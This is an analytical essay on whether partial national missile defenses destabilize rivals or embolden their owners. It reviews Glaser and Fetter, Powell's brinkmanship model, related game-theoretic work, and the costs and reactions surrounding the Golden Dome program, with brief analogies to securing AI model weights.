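Glaser and Fetter thought stability was possible even if the United States might expand its shield. A rival could keep a larger force than it currently needed, or the capacity to build one as fast as the shield grew. They were more alarmed by the possibility that a rival would act before a large shield was ready. China, for example, might see those years as a window in which it could still stop Taiwan's drift toward independence. This pressure would last for years, unlike the fear of a first strike, which works over hours or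 days in a crisis.

The window argument is strongest for a rival that expects the shield to work and does not expect to regain its ability to retaliate. China did not obviously fit that description. A US intelligence estimate in 2000 reportedly found that China could deploy up to 200 intercontinental warheads by 2015, and Glaser and Fetter expected it to be able to overwhelm a limited shield eventually. They presented the window as a possibility, and it probably deserves no more weight.

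It is easier to check their prediction that China would try to deploy at least as many warheads as the United States had interceptors. In 2016, Glaser and Fetter counted about 45 Chinese missiles able to reach American cities, against 44 American interceptors. This close match proves little, because they had expected China to modernize its force even if the United States built no defense.

The 2016 article estimates how well the 44 interceptors would have done after an American attack that left China with 25 mobile missiles. If four in five launch successfully, 20 warheads head for the United States. Two interceptors are fired at each warhead, and each has a 30 percent chance of a hit, so a warhead gets past both with probability 0.7², or 49 percent, and about 10 arrive. If China also uses decoys and attacks the tracking radars, nearly all 20 arrive. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long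 replied that in a long arms race the United States could limit the damage far more than in this estimate.

In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons as answers to American missile defense, and Sankaran and Fetter judge that the weapons' common features would make little sense for any other purpose. They also suggest that the hundreds of missile silos China was building by 2021 may be part of its response. Yet the American system had hit its target in only about half of its 20 flight tests, mostly under favorable conditions. A defense with a poor test record can therefore provoke a serious reaction, but how much of the buildup it caused is much less certain. The Russian and Chinese governments had reasons to blame American policy for programs they wanted anyway, parts of Russia's arms industry exaggerated the threat, and one researcher cited in the 2016 article reported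 that China's own missile defense work was making it less anxious about the American system.

### Ways to reduce the alarm

Glaser and Fetter's preferred remedy was a shield that physically could not reach a major power's missiles. A boost-phase interceptor hits a missile in the first few minutes of flight, while its engines are still burning and before it can release decoys. To reach the missile in time, the interceptor must be launched within several hundred kilometers of the launch site. Ships in the Sea of Japan could therefore cover North Korea, but not launch sites deep inside Russia or China. Moscow and Beijing might still worry about what would come next, so they argued that the United States should also commit not to add Alaskan-type interceptors. Sankaran and Fetter later revived the idea with drones as launch platforms. They calculated that drone-launched interceptors might stop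 North Korea's liquid-fueled missiles, but could not reach solid-fueled ones launched from the country's northwest without Chinese cooperation.

Moderate security around model weights is also selective, but a foreign government cannot easily check which of its own spies it would stop. An interceptor's range is easier to check because anyone can measure it on a map.

If the United States insisted on the Alaskan system, the second-best remedy was a treaty that capped warheads and interceptors together. Under a joint ceiling of 2,000, for example, a country with 250 interceptors could keep 1,750 warheads, while a rival without interceptors could keep 2,000. In theory, an interceptor should count as *p*/*s* warheads, where *p* is its chance of destroying an incoming warhead and *s* is the share of the rival's warheads that the rival could still launch after a first strike. If both are one half,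 an interceptor offsets one deployed warhead. If the rival could launch only a tenth of its warheads, the same interceptor offsets five, because the rival has to deploy ten warheads for each one it can launch.

Glaser and Fetter proposed counting one for one because the two governments would never agree on *p* and *s*. This compromise favors the country with the defense when its rival's forces are vulnerable, so it makes sense that Glaser and Fetter also wanted the United States to reduce its threat to Russian missiles directly, for instance by replacing high-yield warheads with lower-yield ones. To guard against a sudden expansion of the defense, Russia could keep spare warheads in storage and monitor American production of interceptors.

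China had too few missiles for this kind of bargain, so the main thing the United States could do was accept that China would build more. Washington should say publicly that it was reasonable for China to want a force able to overwhelm the shield, even if that meant 200 warheads or more. (The United States was then claiming to need at least 2,500 of its own.) Once China had such a force and the United States did not enlarge the shield in reply, Beijing would have good evidence that the shield was meant for North Korea. That might take two decades or more, though less with a smaller shield.

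Critics expected Americans who wanted a tougher policy to cite the Chinese buildup as proof of bad intentions, even though the shield would have helped cause it. They also warned that a limited system might become the first step toward a full one.

### Would the owner take more risks?

Many supporters hoped that a limited missile defense would make the United States more willing to intervene against nuclear-armed regional powers. If North Korea could destroy an American city, a president might hesitate to defend South Korea, and a missile defense might reduce that hesitation. Wilkening considered this the principal benefit, because a defense would lower the risk of intervening.

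Glaser and Fetter expected little effect of this kind. They thought leaders would stay cautious unless they believed the shield was almost perfect, and would have no good grounds for that belief because nobody could test the system against a real attack. An enemy could also bring a weapon in by ship or smuggle it across the border. Based on the drug trade, Glaser and Fetter put the chance of successful smuggling at 90 percent or more. They also thought the American interests at stake in a regional war would rarely be worth losing a city.

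Wilkening suggests that a useful shield should have, for example, an 80 percent chance of stopping every warhead when fewer than ten are fired. To meet that standard against nine warheads, it would need about a 97.5 percent chance of stopping each one, assuming that the interceptions succeed or fail independently. A president would still face a one-in-five chance of at least one nuclear warhead getting through.

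Glaser and Fetter separately argue that a missile shield would make the country less safe if leaders mistakenly trusted it, because it would encourage an overly risky foreign policy. Suppose an enemy has five warheads and the president believes the shield will stop each of them 95 percent of the time. The president expects a 23 percent chance that at least one gets through. If the true interception rate is 50 percent, the chance is 97 percent. Glaser and Fetter do not estimate how likely such a mistake is. Their argument also does not support the broader idea that partial defenses make their owners reckless even when the owners judge the defenses correctly, though Robert Powell's work does.

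James Lindsay and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution thought this analysis undervalued limited missile defense. They agreed that the defense should not threaten Russia or China, but raised three objections in *Limited National and Allied Missile Defense* (2002), an exchange of letters with Glaser and Fetter.

The first was that deterrence stops working on a leader who is about to be overthrown. In the 1991 Gulf War, they argued, Washington and Saddam Hussein had an implicit bargain that the coalition would leave his regime in place if he did not use chemical or biological weapons. Had the coalition marched on Baghdad, he would have had no reason to hold back. A future leader with two or three nuclear missiles might fire one at a small American or European city and threaten larger ones unless the invaders withdrew.

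Their second objection was that such missiles could intimidate Americans and their allies before a war began. The Senate authorized the Gulf War by only 52 votes to 47, even though Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no missile that could reach the United States. If Iraq had been able to threaten American cities with nuclear weapons, the vote could easily have gone the other way, and a shield might have helped prevent that. Finally, they doubted that the United States could reliably destroy an enemy's missiles on the ground. A shield could intercept any that survived, which would make a preemptive attack more realistic.

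Glaser and Fetter answered that the decision to overthrow a regime belongs entirely to the United States, and that if the enemy has nuclear weapons, it is better to fight a limited war that restores the original border. They thought missiles on the ground would be hard to hide, since each would stand nearly 100 feet tall, weigh about 100 tons and need hours of preparation. But they agreed that a shield could usefully back up an incomplete preemptive attack. They also allowed one possible exception to their view of the owner effect. If leaving a regime in power seemed extremely dangerous, perhaps because it might give a nuclear weapon to terrorists, an imperfect shield could tip the decision toward a preventive war. In that case, though, it would be better to act before the regime had nuclear missiles. They repeated their warning that a shield would make the country less safe if American leaders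 overestimated it and marched to Baghdad as a result.

Lindsay and O'Hanlon described the owner effect as a benefit, and their version does not need an almost perfect shield. Three senators changing sides would have defeated the Gulf War resolution, so a small change in confidence can matter when a decision is close. Glaser and Fetter's reply is mostly about what leaders should do. They wrote that a shield "should rarely" restore much freedom of action, and that leaders "could not reasonably" be certain it would work. That may be good advice, but it does not predict how a nervous Congress or a confident president would act. It is also a little odd that they expected all three governments to misread one another's motives but American leaders to judge their own shield soberly. Lindsay and O'Hanlon had no direct evidence either, and conceded that a shield might not have been enough to reassure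 Congress.

Later events show how mistaken confidence could arise. Sankaran and Fetter describe officials who dismissed failed tests as normal setbacks, with Rumsfeld invoking the Wright brothers. In 2019 government auditors found that the agency building the system accepted models of enemy missiles that nobody had properly vetted. But some military officers who would have to rely on the system, including members of the Joint Staff, doubted its practical value, so the builders' optimism did not spread to everyone. The United States did march to Baghdad in 2003, but the invasion tested neither side's prediction, because the United States had not yet declared any interceptors operational and Iraq had no long-range missile for them to stop.

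## Powell's model of risk-taking behind a partial shield

Glaser and Fetter worried about leaders who trusted a shield too much. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) found that a shield could make a nuclear attack on the United States more likely even if American leaders knew exactly how well it worked. He published the article a few months after President Bush ordered the deployment of a national missile defense. His model defines the owner effect precisely enough to show what it depends on.

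### A crisis as an auction

The model starts from an old problem in deterrence theory. If two states can each retaliate with nuclear weapons, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because that would be suicidal. Schelling argued that a state can still credibly threaten to do something that raises the chance of a war nobody wants. He wrote that the participants in a crisis "are not fully in control of events." A radar may give a false alarm, or a local commander may fire without orders. In this kind of contest, which strategists call brinkmanship, the risk grows the longer both states hold on, until one of them finds it too high and backs down.

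The states in Powell's model raise the risk of nuclear war reluctantly, and only because they dislike backing down even more. Powell thinks this fits the Cuban missile crisis. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found that leading officials in 1962 believed a nuclear war could start without either side deliberately choosing it, accepted some risk of one, and used that risk to influence Soviet choices.

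Powell treats such a crisis as an auction in which the bids are risks. Each state decides how high it will let the danger climb before it quits. Suppose the United States would hold on until the chance of disaster reached 8 percent, and its adversary would quit at 3 percent. The United States prevails when the adversary quits, but by then both have run a 3 percent risk. Unlike an ordinary auction, where the losing bidder pays nothing, the loser here runs the same risk as the winner, so a state that knows it will be outbid has no reason to bid. Crises therefore happen only when it is unclear who would hold on longer, and each side can hope that the other will quit first.

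### How much risk is worth running

For each state, a crisis can end in three ways. The state prevails, which is worth *w*. It submits, which costs *s*. Or events get out of control and it suffers a nuclear attack, which costs *d*. Let *r* be the chance of the attack, and suppose the state somehow knew that the other side would give in once the risk reached *r*. Its expected payoff from holding on is then *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*, while backing down gives it −*s*. Holding on is at least as good when

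*w*(1 − *r*) − *dr* ≥ −*s*, which rearranges to *r* ≤ (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*).

The right-hand side is the largest risk the state would run to be sure of prevailing. Powell calls it the state's resolve:

*R* = (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*).

Resolve rises when winning is worth more or submitting is worse, and falls when the disaster would be worse. Only the proportions matter, so the units are arbitrary. Suppose winning has a payoff of 1, submitting 0 and a nuclear attack −9. Resolve is then 10 percent, because at that risk the expected gain and the expected loss are both 0.9.

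States normally bid much less than this, because in a real crisis no amount of risk guarantees the other side will quit. In Powell's baseline case, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent.

### What a shield changes

A missile shield does nothing to keep a crisis under control, but it makes losing control less costly for its owner. Powell gives the shield an effectiveness *e*, from 0 for a useless one to 1 for a perfect one, and reduces the expected cost of an attack from *d* to (1 − *e*)*d*. The owner then behaves as if its resolve were

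*R*(*e*) = (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + (1 − *e*)*d*).

This is its effective resolve. The table continues the example, with *w* = 1, *s* = 0 and *d* = 9. The last column is effective resolve multiplied by 1 − *e*, the chance that the shield fails.

| Effectiveness | Expected cost of an attack | Effective resolve | Chance of being struck at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 18% | 9% |
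| 0.8 | 1.8 | 36% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 69% | 3% |

Resolve rises slowly at first and then very fast as the shield becomes more effective. An 80 percent effective shield adds 26 percentage points of resolve compared with no shield, and raising effectiveness from 80 to 95 percent adds another 33.

A shield can raise its owner's chance of being struck, even though the last column shows that an owner at the limit of its resolve accepts a lower chance as the shield gets better. An owner without a shield is often nowhere near that limit, because it sees that its adversary would outlast it and stays out of the dispute. Suppose the United States expects its adversary to hold on until the risk reaches 20 percent. Without a shield, outlasting the adversary is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so the United States backs down and runs no risk. With an 80 percent effective shield, it is worth 0.8 × 1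 − 0.2 × 1.8, or 0.44, so the United States presses on. The shield therefore raises the chance of an attack from zero to 20 percent and the chance of a warhead landing from zero to 4 percent.

In this example, the United States knows how good its shield is and what it is risking, and it prefers the gamble. Powell insists that the added danger comes from pressing harder in a crisis, and that it would exist even if leaders judged the shield correctly.

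Overconfidence would add to this effect. If American leaders believed the shield was 95 percent effective when it was really 50 percent effective, they would act with a resolve of 69 percent instead of the 18 percent that an accurate estimate would give them. Honest test results could lower their resolve to 18 percent, but not to the 10 percent they had without a shield.

### Where the danger peaks

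Powell's full model adds two steps before the bidding. The United States decides whether to intervene against a small nuclear state, and that state then decides whether to resist. The bidding starts only if neither gives way. Each side knows its own resolve but has only a rough idea of the other's.

To draw the curves, Powell assumed that the adversary sees an even chance that American resolve is 10 percent or less. He also assumed that the United States is 90 percent confident that the adversary's resolve is 10 percent or more, which is how the model represents a "rogue state." The conventional fighting that creates the risk is assumed to do 1 percent as much harm to the United States as a nuclear attack would, and 10 percent as much harm to the adversary as nuclear retaliation would.

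Solving the equations in Powell's appendix with these numbers gives the approximate values below. They average over all the levels of resolve each side might have and include disputes in which one side gives way immediately.

| Shield effectiveness | US intervenes | Adversary resists | US quits at once if resisted | Nuclear attack on the US | US is struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 90% | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
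| 50% | 54% | 90% | 86% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 58% | 87% | 54% | 7% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 62% | 84% | 32% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 95% | 67% | 78% | 17% | 23% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 79% | 57% | 3% | 29% | 0.3% |
| 99.9% | 92% | 15% | under 1% | 10% | 0.01% |

The chance of an attack keeps rising until the shield is almost perfect. Even at 99.9 percent effectiveness, an attack is far more likely than with no shield, so Powell concludes that the shield has to be "virtually flawless" before it makes an attack less likely. The chance that a warhead lands peaks earlier, at between 80 and 90 percent effectiveness, because beyond that point the shield improves faster than the risk of attack grows. A warhead is less likely to land than with no shield only when the shield is more than 99 percent effective.

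The rise and fall occurs because a shield changes which side looks more determined. Without one, the adversary is clearly willing to risk more, so the United States rarely contests the issue for long. A good shield brings the two sides closer in determination, so both can expect to win. A nearly perfect shield makes the United States the clear favorite, and the adversary usually gives way.

Moderate shields hardly affect whether the United States intervenes or the adversary resists. In the table, a 50 percent effective shield makes American intervention about one percentage point more likely and leaves resistance almost unchanged. Powell concludes that defenses would give the United States little freedom of action unless they were very good. Shields have a larger effect after the adversary resists. Without a shield, the United States nearly always gives up, but with an 80 percent effective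 shield it stays in almost half the time. Most of the added danger comes from those confrontations.

In this model, even a moderate shield that is 50 percent effective raises the chance of an attack about twelvefold, although from almost nothing. The danger is greatest when defenses are good but imperfect, which is the range American planners were aiming for. Powell cites a reported design requirement of 95 percent effectiveness against a small attack. William Perry, a former defense secretary, thought the system might reach 80 to 90 percent on the test range within a few years and do much worse in practice.

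Those percentages do not translate directly into *e*, which measures the share of expected damage the shield removes. Wilkening's useful shield, for example, would have about a 97.5 percent chance of stopping any one warhead but only an 80 percent chance of stopping all nine. If a single warhead would be nearly as disastrous as nine, the shield's *e* is close to 0.8. A shield can therefore stop nearly every individual warhead and still be in the dangerous range.

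The expected American payoff still rises as the shield becomes more effective, because the United States wins more disputes and suffers less on average from each attack. The model therefore supports the claim that a partial defense can lead to more attacks, but not the stronger claim that the owner would be better off with no defense. However, this payoff is for the state as a single decision maker. Residents of a city that might be hit, or of an allied country where the conventional war would be fought, could weigh the risks differently.

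### How much depends on the adversary

Powell describes the numbers as "only intended to be suggestive." The most important is the adversary's resolve, meaning the risk of nuclear retaliation it would accept to get its way. The United States is assumed to be 90 percent confident that this is at least 10 percent. Because the probability distribution in the appendix has a long upper tail, this modest-sounding assumption implies that the United States sees an even chance that its adversary would accept a risk of about 83 percent. This is hard to believe of any dispute that does not threaten the regime's survival.

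Powell argues that no elaborate calculation is needed when a regime's survival is at stake. A small state's leaders will nearly always risk more to stay in power than the United States will risk to remove them, so nuclear weapons should protect them from being overthrown unless the United States has a virtually flawless shield. This goes against Lindsay and O'Hanlon's hope that a limited defense could have made it safer to march on the capital of a nuclear-armed Iraq.

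All of Powell's curves for shields use the highly resolute adversary. If the adversary's resolve is instead drawn from the same range as America's, with a midpoint of 10 percent, the same equations give very different results. The chance of an attack is 2.8 percent without a shield, 3.5 percent with a 50 percent effective one and 2.9 percent with an 80 percent effective one. The chance of being struck falls from 2.8 percent to 1.8 percent and then to 0.6 percent. Powell notes that the peak comes later the more resolute the adversary seems to be, but the difference is larger than that remark suggests. A shield is dangerous in this model mainly when its owner starts out as the less determined side. If the two sides start out about equally determined, a shield soon makes its owner the clear favorite, which leads to fewer long crises.

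Powell's model leaves out several things that rivals do in practice. It covers a single crisis, so the adversary cannot build more missiles or strike before the shield is ready. The adversary also knows how effective the shield is. It can respond only by resisting less often and quitting sooner, which is the reverse of the alarm that Glaser and Fetter expected from Russia and China. Powell's results are therefore about the owner effect alone. The model also has only two players. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Games* points out that coalitions become important when there are more. In exercises with several nuclear-armed players, the players readied and fired their weapons less often as defenses became more widespread. Role-playing of this kind is weak evidence, but it suggests that results for two states may not hold for a group.

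The idea of effective resolve applies to model weights only if the defense lowers the expected loss from the particular disaster the owner is risking. A company that worries about theft could reasonably build a more valuable model once its security improves, because the expected loss from theft is lower. Better security would not reduce the damage if the company rushed and lost control of the model. Security could affect the risk of losing control only through the company's lead over its competitors, which is the subject of the race models for AI developers.

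### Variations on brinkmanship

Powell's results depend on the rules of the game. In the 2003 model, a more resolute state always bids more and can expect to do better. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, an earlier Powell model in which the states bargain by taking turns, greater resolve can make a state less likely to prevail and lower its payoff, and reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. So a shield that raises a state's resolve might not have the effects in the table.

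The 2003 model also assumes that states can decide only when to quit and, as Powell admits, cannot influence how fast the danger grows. Powell's later article, *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), relaxes part of this by letting the challenger choose how much military force to use, with more force bringing more risk. In this version, the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. If a shield makes its owner look more determined, it might therefore lead a challenger to begin more cautiously, although the article's summary does not mention shields.

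In Schram (2025), *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, the defending state chooses its conventional forces in advance, and that choice affects how long a war lasts. Longer wars leave more time for a nuclear accident, and Schram assumes that evenly matched armies fight longer. If a conventional ending to an even fight is four times as likely at any moment as a nuclear one, the war has a one in five chance of turning nuclear. If one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, the same formula gives about 8 percent. States may therefore reduce the nuclear risk by acting with more force and finishing quickly, as Schram thinks the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. Schram does not analyze partial shields, but by the same logic, an American president with one might use the added freedom to intervene with overwhelming force, and the risk would then grow less than Powell's curves suggest.

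### Shields in a long rivalry

The economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, ask whether a shield makes peace harder to keep between two states that face each other year after year. They assume that the threat of permanent conflict keeps the peace. Each state compares the value of continued peace with what it could get from a surprise attack followed by retaliation. A shield makes attacking more tempting because it reduces the harm from retaliation. They relate this to Powell's finding that defenses make their owners more assertive, but the mechanism is different because their attacker starts a war deliberately, while Powell's owner only accepts a greater chance of one.

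In the second version of the model, each state has slightly different information and worries that the other may be about to attack. A shield makes its owner less afraid of a surprise attack, which gives it less reason to strike first, a benefit the first version left out. Whether this reassurance outweighs the effect of protection against retaliation depends on how much the states care about the future, because the reassurance matters only in the first period of a war, while the protection lasts as long as the war does.

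An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a shield is worth 1 unit per period to its owner in an ongoing war and takes 1 unit from an enemy who attacks by surprise. Suppose also that being caught by surprise is 20 units worse than both sides attacking together. If each state values the next period half as much as the present one, the shield helps keep the peace if it is worth more than about 1.05 units to the victim of a surprise attack. If each values the next period 90 percent as much, the shield has to be worth about 9.5 units to the victim. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that one-sided shields will probably be destabilizing between patient states. They prefer defensive alliances that help a member only when someone else attacks it first, because these protect the victim without protecting an aggressor from retaliation. But such alliances work only if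 outsiders can tell who started the war.

In *Defensive Weapons and Star Wars*, Giacomello and Lambertini (2016) object that a nuclear war could not go on forever, so they replace permanent conflict with a single round of punishment. In their model, peace lasts if both states are patient enough, and shields change how patient they need to be only if the shields are unequal. With one typical setting, each state must value the next period at least 25 percent as much as the present one. If only one state has a shield, and it stops 30 percent of the damage, the minimum rises to 51 percent for that state and falls to 12 percent for its unprotected rival.

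The Office of Technology Assessment feared that if two sides had equal, moderately good shields, each could gain by striking first. Giacomello and Lambertini do not find this danger, but their model cannot produce it because an attack never destroys any of the other side's missiles. Their result better supports the claim that a one-sided shield tempts its owner than the claim that matching shields are safe.

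Other scholars view shields more favorably. Stephen Quackenbush applied perfect deterrence theory, which asks whether each side would really prefer fighting to giving in. According to *National Missile Defense and (dis) Satisfaction* (Quackenbush and Drury, 2011), that earlier research found that missile defense generally strengthens deterrence, mainly because it makes the defender's threat to retaliate more believable. This is close to Powell's idea that a shield raises effective resolve, and the disagreement is largely about the consequences. If the challenger sees the greater resolve and never starts a dispute, the shield has kept the peace, but if the challenger is unsure and tests it, the defender is now more willing to let the crisis continue.

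Frank Zagare, who helped develop the theory, is more cautious than Quackenbush. In *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now* (2013), he explains that the favorable result depends on the conditions Quackenbush assumed and does not follow from the theory itself. He thinks an American shield would not seriously weaken stability under some conditions, but probably would in the long run if it antagonized Russia or China.

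Quackenbush and Drury tried to test that last possibility by examining whether American missile defense programs made other governments less satisfied with the international order. They used records of international events from 1985 to 2004 and United Nations votes from 1985 to 2008. In an extract reprinted by Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, they report "no support at all" for the usual informal arguments against the American program. This counts against the idea that missile defense causes broad diplomatic resentment. It is much weaker evidence about arms programs, because a government can expand those without changing how it votes at the UN, and because most of the period came before the United States had a national shield in operation. The study also does not test Powell's main claim, which concerns how a shield's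 owner behaves in a nuclear crisis, and the United States has not yet had to decide how far to trust its shield with missiles possibly on the way.

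## Golden Dome and the reaction to a shield not yet built

Golden Dome is an American plan for a far larger shield than the one Glaser and Fetter studied in 2001. President Donald Trump ordered it on January 27, 2025. Until then, American policy was to defend the country against small attacks and accidental launches, and to deter Russia and China with the threat of retaliation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), calls for protection against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries," a phrase that covers Russia and China as well as North Korea.

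The order calls for interceptors to defeat a "countervalue" attack, meaning one aimed at cities, and for ways to destroy missiles before launch. That combination was central to the first-strike argument made by critics of SDI. The order also commits the United States to guaranteeing its own ability to retaliate, which those critics would have welcomed.

### A smaller first stage

Trump announced on May 20, 2025 that he had chosen a design. According to the Trump administration's transcript, *Remarks on United States Missile Defense and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), he said the system would have a success rate "very close to a hundred percent," cost $175 billion and take about three years. He attributed the success rate figure to Michael Guetlein, the Space Force general he was putting in charge, though Guetlein gave no such figure in his own remarks that day. When a reporter mentioned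 critics who thought the system might not work and could start an arms race in space, Trump said they were wrong.

By September 2026 the immediate goal was more modest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), Guetlein said the program was giving priority to defending against attacks by rogue states and "decapitation," a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, would mostly link existing equipment. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

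By the logic of the 1980s debate, defending leaders and command posts is among the less alarming kinds of missile defense, because it helps a country retaliate after an attack. Russia's missile defenses have a similar purpose. But Guetlein was describing what would come first, and Russian and Chinese planners also have to consider what the shield might become by 2035.

The most ambitious part of the plan is a fleet of satellites carrying boost-phase interceptors. Twelve contractors passed a first round of ground tests in the summer of 2026, and flight tests are to begin in 2027. Guetlein told a House subcommittee in April that he would not build these interceptors if they proved too expensive, according to DefenseScoop's *CBO estimates Golden Dome-like missile shield could cost $1.2T over 2 decades* (2026).

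Money is the more immediate problem. Congress provided about $24 billion in July 2025 through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending on a party-line vote. For 2027, the Pentagon requested more than $17 billion by the same route and only about $400 million through its regular budget. Guetlein warned in August that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made the funding a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). In November, a Republican-led committee cut the request and said that depending on reconciliation threatened the program's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The program's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the same week that work was continuing with 2026 money the program had already committed (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing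 Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

### What $1.2 trillion would buy

Estimates of the total cost vary enormously, largely because they cover different systems and periods.

| Date | Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | $161 billion to $542 billion | Space-based interceptors against one or two North Korean missiles, over 20 years |
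| May 2025 | President Trump | $175 billion | The completed system |
| March 2026 | General Guetlein | $185 billion | The Pentagon's program, over 10 years |
| May 2026 | CBO | $1.2 trillion | A system broadly like the one in Trump's order, over 20 years |

The Pentagon has kept most of its Golden Dome design secret, and a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) official said in August 2026 that the Pentagon had refused the office's requests for briefings. For its second estimate, *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), the CBO therefore had to invent a design that would do roughly what the order required. The Pentagon's figure is lower, perhaps because the Pentagon plans to build much less or expects other parts of the defense budget to pay for some of the system.

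About 60 percent of the CBO's total goes to the satellites. They have only three to five minutes to reach a missile before its engines burn out, so they must orbit low, where atmospheric drag limits each one to about five years of service. The CBO calculated that engaging ten intercontinental missiles launched at almost the same time would take 7,800 satellites at $22 million each. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) adds that nearly 1,600 replacements would be needed each year. The first set would cost about $172 billion, almost exactly what Trump had said the whole system would cost. The replacements would add about $34 billion a year.

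The satellites do badly on Nitze's test of whether a defense is cheaper to expand than the attack. Developing, deploying and maintaining them for 20 years would cost about $720 billion, or $72 billion for each of the ten missiles. If the fleet had to grow in proportion to the attack, each missile a rival added to its first salvo would add another $72 billion to the cost of the defense, far more than any intercontinental missile costs. In 2025, Senator Angus King of Maine told officials that the "economics don't work" against hundreds or thousands of missiles.

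Ground-based interceptors are much cheaper. The CBO's design includes 180 of the largest kind at three sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. If four or five are fired at each warhead, as is usually assumed, they could engage 36 to 45 warheads. With all its layers, the system could engage every missile in a North Korean attack or a small Russian or Chinese one, but a full-scale attack by Russia or China could overwhelm it. The CBO cautions that engaging a missile does not guarantee destroying it.

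### Has the claim changed American behavior?

A success rate near 100 percent has little technical support. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) concluded that no missile defense built so far has proved effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles. It expected American defenses to remain weak for the next 15 years even against the only attacks it considered, a single North Korean missile or a salvo of ten. It did not assess the Golden Dome design, which was not yet public, or Russian and Chinese forces, which are larger and more advanced and would be harder to stop.

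Trump also pointed to Israel, where he said almost nothing had got through out of some 500 missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* replies that Israel's record is no evidence that Golden Dome would work. Israel's Iron Dome reportedly stops 80 to 90 percent of the targets it engages, but these are short-range rockets, which are far easier to hit than nuclear warheads arriving from another continent. (The two assessments are not fully independent, because the physicist Laura Grego works for the Union and co-chaired the Physical Society's study.)

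A president who acted on the claim could take very large risks. In the earlier example from Powell's model, a state had a resolve of 10 percent without a shield. If its leader believed that a shield removed 99 percent of the expected damage, its effective resolve would rise to 92 percent.

It is much less clear that anyone has acted on it. Trump was promoting an expensive program and talking about a future system. When a reporter said that military commanders had called the existing defenses adequate, he answered, "There really is no current system." A leader who believes that has no reason to feel protected yet. He might even be more cautious for a few years, putting off a confrontation until the shield is ready.

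Officials have so far claimed more for Golden Dome than engineers can support. This could lead to overconfidence, but it does not establish that American leaders have taken more risk. Showing that would require a crisis in which they did something they would otherwise have avoided, and evidence that the shield, or the expectation of it, affected the decision. Guetlein's narrower goals and his willingness to drop the satellites suggest that the people building the system are more realistic than the president was in his announcement.

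### What Russia and China said

The effect on rivals is easier to see, at least in words. On May 8, 2025, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin called the program "deeply destabilizing" in the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Trump did not present his chosen design or claim near-perfect protection until 12 days later, so they were objecting to the January order and to what they thought it revealed about American intentions.

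The statement describes almost the same danger as Glaser did in the 1980s. An attacker would first strike its opponent's forces with precision conventional weapons, possibly together with nuclear ones, and then use its defenses to "repel a radically weakened retaliatory strike." This fear is most reasonable for a system like the CBO's, which could handle a few dozen warheads but not a major salvo.

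The two governments also complained that the United States no longer accepted any link between limits on offensive and defensive weapons. They said it was seeking "absolute strategic security" at other countries' expense, which would encourage an arms race and make arms control much harder. They repeated the main points in Beijing in May 2026, calling Golden Dome an "obvious threat to strategic stability," according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026).

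China and Russia objected to American missile defense before Golden Dome existed. *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025) notes that a 2019 joint statement had already warned that American missile defense plans would have an "extremely negative effect" on stability. The 2025 statement was longer and much more specific about how a first strike might work. It also attacked the expansion of American alliances, the deployment of shorter-range missiles near Russian and Chinese territory, and the AUKUS partnership with Australia and Britain. Like the two governments' earlier complaints, these statements are good evidence of their official position but weaker evidence of what drives their decisions.

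### What they were already building

China's new missile silos and the Russian weapons that Putin presented in 2018 predate Golden Dome. The two governments may have been responding to the earlier, limited shield or to a larger one they expected, but these programs aren't evidence of the effect of Trump's order.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in the case of hypersonic weapons, which fly very fast and can maneuver to avoid interceptors. Fulco's *US-China-Russia Hypersonic Weapons Race Accelerates* describes a three-way competition in which the United States is also buying new missiles. Trump's order cites the next generation of Russian and Chinese weapons as a reason to build the shield, which Moscow and Beijing can in turn cite as a reason to build more of those weapons.

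Other events of 2026 are also hard to attribute to Golden Dome. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired early in the year without a replacement. Russia and China blamed American irresponsibility, and Russia backed China's refusal to join any new talks. American opponents of extending the treaty argued that the United States needed freedom to respond to China's buildup. On the day of the second joint statement, Russia released footage from a large nuclear exercise with Belarus. It showed Iskander-M missiles, which lack the range to reach the United States and have no obvious connection with a shield there.

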